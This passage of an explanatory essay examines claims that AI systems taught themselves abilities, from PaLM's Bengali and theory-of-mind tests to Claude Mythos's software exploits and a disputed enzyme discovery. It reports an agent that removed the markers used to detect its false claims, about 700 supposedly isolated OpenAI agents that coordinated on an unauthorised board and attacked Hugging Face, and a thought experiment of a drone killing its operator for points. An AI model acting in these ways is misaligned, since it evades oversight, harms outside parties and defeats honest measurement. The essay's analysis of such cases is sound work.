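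The language models' weights stayed fixed, and people set the test problems, the rule for choosing agents and the outer program that ran the rounds. Results were worse when the researchers stopped the agents from building on improved versions of themselves, and also when they kept only the latest version. This is fair evidence that both self-editing and the archive of earlier versions contributed.

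In a side experiment, the researchers set the system to reduce how often agents claimed to have run a tool when they hadn't, which sometimes happened. One agent got a perfect score by changing its own code to remove the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims, which didn't make it any more honest. A system that improves itself by testing gets better at whatever the test measures, so people have to keep the test where the system can't edit it.

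### AI that works on its successors

When an AI system does research on how to build better AI, it does not gain new abilities itself. Any new ability appears in a later model, after a training run that people have so far had to pay for and approve. An early example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, in which Gemini models proposed changes to programs and automatic tests set up by people determined which changes were kept. AlphaEvolve found a way to speed up one of the calculations used in training Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut their total training time by 1 per cent. This made the next model slightly cheaper to train, but not necessarily more able.

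Anthropic published a broader measure in September 2026, in a post on the pace of AI development. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads", with people still supervising. The share rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make these ratings. If Claude tends to overrate or underrate its own contribution, the index will be too high or too low. Independent researchers could check this by rating a sample of the projects without seeing the model's ratings, but they would need access to the company's internal work.

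The company also reports that it found no sustained doubling of the pace of development. The two findings are compatible. If the 26 per cent of work took no time and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, development would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. This calculation is a simplification, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and some of the work it leads might not otherwise have been done. Experiments also still have to wait for chips.

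Whether progress would speed up without limit depends on how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next. Imagine that AI did all of the research, and that its output doubled every time AI software became twice as good. Let r be the number of times the software doubles in quality for each doubling of all the research done so far. Then

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r − 1)

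If r is 0.5, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the researchers improve, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If r is 1, the pace stays constant. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the last, and progress accelerates. Any need for human judgement or more chips weakens the feedback further.

The index doesn't measure r. A company could automate nearly all of its research and still see progress slow down if the remaining problems were hard enough. The absence of a doubling so far isn't conclusive either, because Claude led almost none of this work as recently as February, and a new method may take months to reach a finished model. Better evidence would be a series of models that each took less time to develop than the last, for the same improvement and with similar numbers of chips and staff.

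### The attack on Hugging Face

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried out an attack from 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and an independent investigation by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, both published in August. METR reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

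Nobody had asked the agents to break into a company outside the test, but they could have done so entirely with skills they had when the evaluation began. OpenAI was running the evaluation because it thought the agents might be capable hackers. The break-in shows what the agents did with their abilities, which is a separate question from whether they had taught themselves new ones.

An investigator could test this by giving fresh copies of the agents, with the same weights, a comparable target in a sealed simulation and permission to attack it. If they succeeded, the ability was there before July. If single agents failed but a group with a shared message board succeeded, the group had gained something by pooling what its members found. That would be large-scale adaptation with fixed weights, like the notes that helped GPT-4o with the Game of 24, and it would disappear if the board were removed.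 To show that the agents had learned anything lasting, the investigator would have to compare their weights from before and after.

METR judged that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Models that train for long periods on scored tasks might well come to pay attention to the scorer, although one incident can't establish that this happened here. If it did, the training environment contributed to the conduct as well as the skill, and a developer could look for the same tendency in tests unrelated to hacking.

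The distinction affects what a developer should do next. If the agents had acquired a new ability, OpenAI would need to repeat its tests of what they can do. Since they may only have used an old ability in a new way, OpenAI also needs tests of what they will do without permission, and barriers between them that hold even when hundreds of agents try to get past them.

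## How public claims of self-taught abilities have been checked

People usually hear that an AI system "taught itself" something from a broadcast, a social media post or a company announcement, which rarely includes much about how the system was trained. A reader can check such a claim in six steps:

1. Decide what "taught itself" means. It could mean that nobody wrote rules for the ability, that the developers didn't aim for it, that the training data contained no examples of it, or that the system chose what to study.
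2. Find out what the pretraining data contained.
3. Find out what later training targeted, through example answers, tasks and rewards.
4. Change the test so that memory doesn't help, either with new questions or with small changes that make the familiar answer wrong.
5. Give the same test to smaller or earlier versions, with the same prompts and scoring.
6. Where possible, train the network again without the relevant data.

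Anyone can take the first step, and it settles some claims immediately, because everything a network learns is self-taught in the sense that nobody wrote the rules. The second and third steps depend on what the developer publishes. The sixth is usually practical only for small models. It also helps to confirm, before starting, that the reported event happened.

### The drone that attacked its operator

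In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone in a simulation. The drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator could forbid a strike. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator, who was keeping it from earning points. When its trainers penalised that, he said, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

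The story spread quickly as an account of a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. Military Strategy Magazine later called his remarks "hypothetical misstatements". There was no trained network to investigate, which a reporter could have found out by asking for the test's date and the simulator's name.

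The thought experiment illustrates a real problem with rewards. Suppose a drone gets 10 points for each site it destroys, and the operator forbids four of every ten strikes. Over ten sites, the drone earns 60 points if the operator is alive and 100 if the operator is dead. If the simulator lets the drone attack the operator without a penalty, training could favour that tactic, much as it led the hide-and-seek agents to ride on boxes. Only an experiment could show whether it would. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face during a test, which makes Hamilton's worry seem more reasonable than it did in 2023, but his story is still not evidence that any drone behaved this way.

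### Bengali on "60 Minutes"

In April 2023 the CBS programme "60 Minutes" reported that a Google AI system had adapted on its own after someone prompted it in Bengali, a language it "was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, said on the programme that the system could translate all of Bengali with very little prompting in the language.

In a Los Angeles Times essay, Theodore Kim called the report credulous and described a reply from Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had fired two years earlier. Mitchell pointed out that the program's training data almost certainly included Bengali, and that the program used parts of an earlier model that could already work in Bengali.

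Her reply drew on Google's paper about PaLM, which lists the languages in the training data. Bengali made up only about 0.03 per cent of the 780 billion training tokens, but that was still more than 200 million tokens. Even at five tokens per word, this would be about 40 million words, or 400 long novels. A few prompts could elicit what the program had learned from that text, but they could not have taught it Bengali vocabulary.

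The claim as broadcast therefore failed at the second step. Google then defended a narrower claim, acknowledging that PaLM had trained on Bengali text but saying that nobody had trained it to translate. That may well be true of what the developers intended. But Briakou and colleagues later found Bengali translation pairs in PaLM's data, so its training included examples of the task as well as the language. Nobody has retrained PaLM without those pairs, so it is unknown how much its ability in Bengali depended on them.

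### The senator and the chemistry

A month before the broadcast, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote on Twitter that nobody had programmed ChatGPT to learn advanced chemistry, but that it "decided to teach itself" and then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that every sentence of his description was incorrect.

That criticism is slightly too harsh, because nobody wrote rules for chemistry into ChatGPT. Murphy's serious mistake was to say that ChatGPT decided to learn chemistry, when OpenAI collected the text it learned from. Textbooks, papers and patents contain a lot of chemistry, and a network that predicts such text well has to learn some of it.

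OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so outsiders couldn't complete the second step. The explanation is still probably right, because small models scored near chance on medicine or certain parts of biology when researchers removed that material before training. Murphy also didn't say what he meant by "advanced". A chemist could test whether ChatGPT could do more than repeat published recipes by asking it to plan how to make a newly designed molecule.

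The mistake matters for policy. The program learned chemistry from text that a company collected, so a senator can ask the company what it collected, what it filtered out and how it tested the result. He would have little to ask its makers about how it learned if the program had decided by itself to study chemistry.

### Theory of mind and a bag of popcorn

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what others believe. Psychologists often test it with stories about false beliefs, a method Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 to study young children. A child who passes understands that someone will look for an object where they think it is, even if it has been moved.

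In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, tested language models on stories about characters with false beliefs in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and can't see inside it, reads the label. A model passes if it predicts that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate.

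GPT-3 versions from before 2022 could hardly do these tasks. The January 2022 version solved 70 per cent of them. The November 2022 version solved 93 per cent, which Kosinski compared to the performance of nine-year-olds. He suggested that the ability might have arisen as a by-product of the models' improving language skills.

Kosinski had compared earlier and later versions, which is the fifth step. But OpenAI had also changed how it trained GPT-3 between versions, adding computer code and fine-tuning on instructions, so the comparison couldn't show that better language skills were the cause. He had also written new stories, which is part of the fourth step, but they followed the pattern of the classic tests. *Noosemia* (2025), a paper on why people attribute intentions to AI, notes that many such tests are likely to be in the training data. A model that had read enough of them might have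 learned that whenever a label is wrong, the person in the story believes it.

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, tested for this within weeks. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he kept Kosinski's stories but changed a detail that should change the answer. In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. In another she can't read, and in a third she filled the bag herself. The November 2022 version of GPT-3 still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate.

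Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a pupil can do every multiplication in the textbook but none with different numbers, a teacher will conclude that the pupil memorised the answers. The argument is persuasive when failures are systematic, as they were here. Occasional failures are weaker evidence, because people also misread altered puzzles. To find out how much weaker, researchers have to test people on the same versions.

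The error with the transparent bag may have another explanation. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on what such models understand, describes work that traced many of these errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world. A model trained only on text has no visual experience of transparent bags. A researcher could separate the two problems by first asking the model whether Sam can see the popcorn. An answer of "no" would mean the model failed to infer that she can see through the bag, while a "yes" followed by "chocolate" would mean it failed to infer what she believes.

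Kosinski made his test much stricter before publishing it in a journal in 2024, under the more neutral title *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Each of the 40 tasks now had one story about a false belief, three similar stories in which the person's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. Each of these eight stories had two prompts, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve the task. If each prompt had two possible answers, random guessing would solve a task once in 65,536 attempts on average.

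The November 2022 model, which had scored 93 per cent on the first test, solved 20 per cent of the new tasks. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-old children. Ullman's objection therefore applied much more to the older model than to GPT-4. The strict marking also exaggerates the difference between the two models, for the reason Schaeffer and colleagues gave about long answers. If mistakes were independent, raising accuracy on single prompts from 90 to 98 per cent would raise the share of tasks solved from 19 to 72 per cent.

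### Faux pas and mouldy crisps

James Strachan and colleagues tested more than the understanding of false beliefs in *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024). They compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people on irony, hints, misleading statements and social blunders. They also wrote new items for the published tests, in case the models had memorised the originals. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on most of the tests, but it did badly on the social blunders test, where Llama 2 did better than people.

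In one of these stories, a woman has just put up new curtains, and a visiting friend calls them horrible and hopes she will replace them. The question is whether the friend knew that the curtains were new. GPT-4 tended to answer that this wasn't stated in the story. When the researchers asked whether the friend more likely knew or didn't know, it usually chose correctly, so it could make the inference but hadn't committed to it. Llama 2's success was misleading, because it tended to say that the speaker didn't know even in versions of the story that implied the opposite.

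Llama 2 originally scored higher than GPT-4 at understanding blunders. Changing the question showed that GPT-4 had the ability, while Llama 2 had a habit of answering in a way that happened to be right. The fourth step should therefore include questions that a model might fail despite having the ability, as well as questions it might pass by recall.

More recent work has tested how well models use the beliefs they infer. Yuling Gu and colleagues wrote short stories for *SimpleToM* (2024). In one, Mary picks up a closed can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the checkout. Leading models of the time usually recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould, but they were much worse at predicting that she would therefore pay for the crisps.

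*Agentic Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion about the research as a whole. Language models match people on static tests, in which they read a story and answer a question. They represent beliefs separately from facts, and some evidence suggests that they use these representations to answer. But their use of beliefs to plan actions is fragile, and often works only when something in the prompt draws attention to the belief. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) examines models' behaviour and reports particular weaknesses in how they represent their own mental states.

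*Noosemia* goes further and concludes that current models only simulate reasoning about minds. That conclusion seems too broad, given the evidence that models represent beliefs internally. This evidence doesn't show that models reason about minds as people do, and researchers still disagree about how people do it.

### Was it spontaneous?

Kosinski's word "spontaneously" is fair if it means that OpenAI didn't set out to teach GPT-3 about false beliefs, but misleading if it means that the training data contained nothing to learn from. Novels, gossip and crime reports are full of people who are deceived or mistaken, and a network predicts what they say next more accurately if it keeps track of what they know. Since 2023, developers have been able to train models on the published tests or on similar stories, so a newer model's success is weaker evidence that the ability was unplanned.

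Removing every story about a mistaken person from a training corpus would be nearly impossible, because most fiction would have to go. Removing the psychology tests and their imitations would be easier. Another approach is to test talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, half a century before Wimmer and Perner's test. If talkie passed tests using new false-belief stories, including Ullman's altered ones, it must have learned the skill from ordinary writing or from the few modern texts that slipped through. A failure would be harder to interpret, because talkie is weaker than current models in other ways.

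Defence writers have used the claim with fewer qualifications. James and Brahimi credit chatbots with "the rudiments of theory of mind", citing success on false-belief tasks. They expect that such abilities, if carefully constrained and validated, will soon make it possible to simulate an adversary's thinking in real time. The longer paper by James and Tennant cites both Kosinski's 2023 version and the study by Strachan and colleagues.

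"Rudiments" is a reasonable word for what those studies found. Simulating an adversary is much harder because it requires predicting what a commander will do, and models have been unreliable at predicting actions from beliefs. A false-belief test is also easier because the story includes every relevant fact and has one right answer. An intelligence officer doesn't know what an enemy commander has seen, and may never find out whether a model's account of the commander's beliefs was right.

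### A computer made of goats

Some studies of human-like traits in AI may be biased from the start. Adrian de Wynter, an AI researcher at Microsoft, examined this in a 2026 paper, *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*. According to IBM's *Think* newsletter (2026), he had peer-reviewed hundreds of computer science papers over two years. He found that 57 per cent began by assuming that language models have human-like traits. Of the papers that set out to study those traits, 77 per cent concluded that the models have them.

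IBM's writer infers that assuming something makes an experiment likely to confirm it, but the two percentages alone can't establish this. If 57 per cent of the papers that studied such traits assumed them, and 77 per cent of all the papers found them, the rate could have been 90 per cent among papers that made the assumption and 60 per cent among the rest. It could also have been 77 per cent in both groups, in which case the assumption made no difference. Some researchers may also have assumed a trait because earlier experiments supported it, and the papers de Wynter reviewed may not be typical of the field.

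To illustrate his point, de Wynter built logic gates in *Age of Empires II*, a 1999 strategy game. A goat standing on grass represents 0 and a goat on a bridge represents 1. He wired the gates into a neural network and described it in the language researchers use for AI. Described this way, the goats seemed to cooperate, pass on information and even be "agentic".

The joke shows that such words can be applied to almost any computation if nobody says what would count as evidence against them. It doesn't show that language models lack the traits, because a network's behaviour depends on what it computes, not on whether goats or chips do the computing. A large enough herd could, in principle, run a model that passes Ullman's tests.

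Researchers can guard against the problem by writing down in advance which result would make them reject the claim that a model has the trait. Ullman in effect did this with his altered stories. Ordinary users don't have this safeguard. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a survey in which most of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and more frequent users tended to attribute more.

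### How Mythos learned to attack software

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because it was so good at attacking software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security. The model also wrote a program that took full control of machines running part of another operating system, FreeBSD. According to Anthropic, engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning.

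Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these abilities, which it called "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Others restated this more strongly. Platformer wrote that the dangers didn't come from "any specialized cyber training". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic didn't train the model on any security-related tasks.

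These are different claims. Anthropic's statement describes its aim, and it would still be true if the model had practised on many security-related problems while learning to code. A programmer who asks why a program crashes when it receives a long message is asking an ordinary debugging question, but the answer may be a flaw that an attacker can use. Anthropic notes that the same improvements help the model both repair flaws and exploit them.

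The pretraining text almost certainly contained explanations of the methods too. The FreeBSD attack used return-oriented programming, in which an attacker who can't insert new code chains together fragments of code already on the machine. Security researchers have written about this technique since 2007. The model had to apply the known method to a new case by joining 20 fragments and splitting them across several network messages.

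The fourth step gives the clearest result. If nobody had noticed the OpenBSD flaw in 27 years, no training document described it, so the model can't have recalled the answer. This is good evidence that the model has a working method for finding flaws, but it doesn't show where the method came from.

Several groups carried out the fifth step. Anthropic had written a month earlier that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and found Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models, in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Two years before, the best models could barely do beginners' tasks. In its tests, the institute told the model to attack and gave it access to a network.

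The size of the step is harder to establish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. But on the company's general index, estimates of how much progress sped up ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on where in the trend the change was assumed to begin. Few tests were hard enough to measure the model precisely. Epoch AI mentions that some people consider OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, the ability probably didn't depend on anything unique to Anthropic's training, although both companies may have trained on similar tasks.

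Nobody outside Anthropic can complete the second and third steps without its training records, and no retraining experiment has tested the claim that the ability was unplanned. Anthropic could run one by training a smaller model without articles about attacks in its pretraining data or memory errors in its coding tasks. If that model could still exploit flaws, general skill at programming would be the better explanation. For now, the claim is plausible but depends on trusting Anthropic's account.

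### Who found the enzymes?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in biology. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method, first drew attention as an unusual repeated sequence in bacterial DNA.

Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed these to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

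People chose the enzyme family and the database, and decided the result was worth pursuing in the laboratory. Anthropic also says training Claude in biology is part of the team's work. The skill was therefore planned, but perhaps no one on the team knew of the finding beforehand.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished research contains "essentially the same finding". The Insider's Russian-language report *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. He had worked with Claude for three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used the drafts to train later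 models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those conversations. The first point is compatible with Mestre's account, because his work was unpublished. The remaining question is the headline of a 2026 Irish Times article, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

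Claude could have reached the same result independently. Mestre says his group analysed data from a 2022 experiment, and Anthropic says Claude found the same experiment by itself. Two careful searches for the same kind of unusual enzyme could easily find the same one if they used some of the same data. But if Mestre's drafts were in the training data, they could have made Claude more likely to notice that pattern among thousands, even if it never reproduced a sentence from them.

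An independent auditor could check the training records and the privacy settings on Mestre's account to see whether his drafts could have been used for training. The auditor could also give Claude the first half of distinctive sentences from the drafts and see whether it completes them, as Waight and colleagues did with phrases from Chinese state media. A correct completion would be strong evidence that the model had seen the drafts, but failure would prove little.

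The most informative test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded anything about the enzymes. If that model picked out the same pattern, his drafts weren't necessary for the discovery. If it didn't, the auditor would still have to rule out that the older model was just less capable. The agents' logs might help show what led one of them to look beside that gene.

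Both groups' findings are also somewhat uncertain. Anthropic's researchers don't yet know what the viral sequences do, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the results were very interesting but preliminary and didn't demonstrate gene editing.
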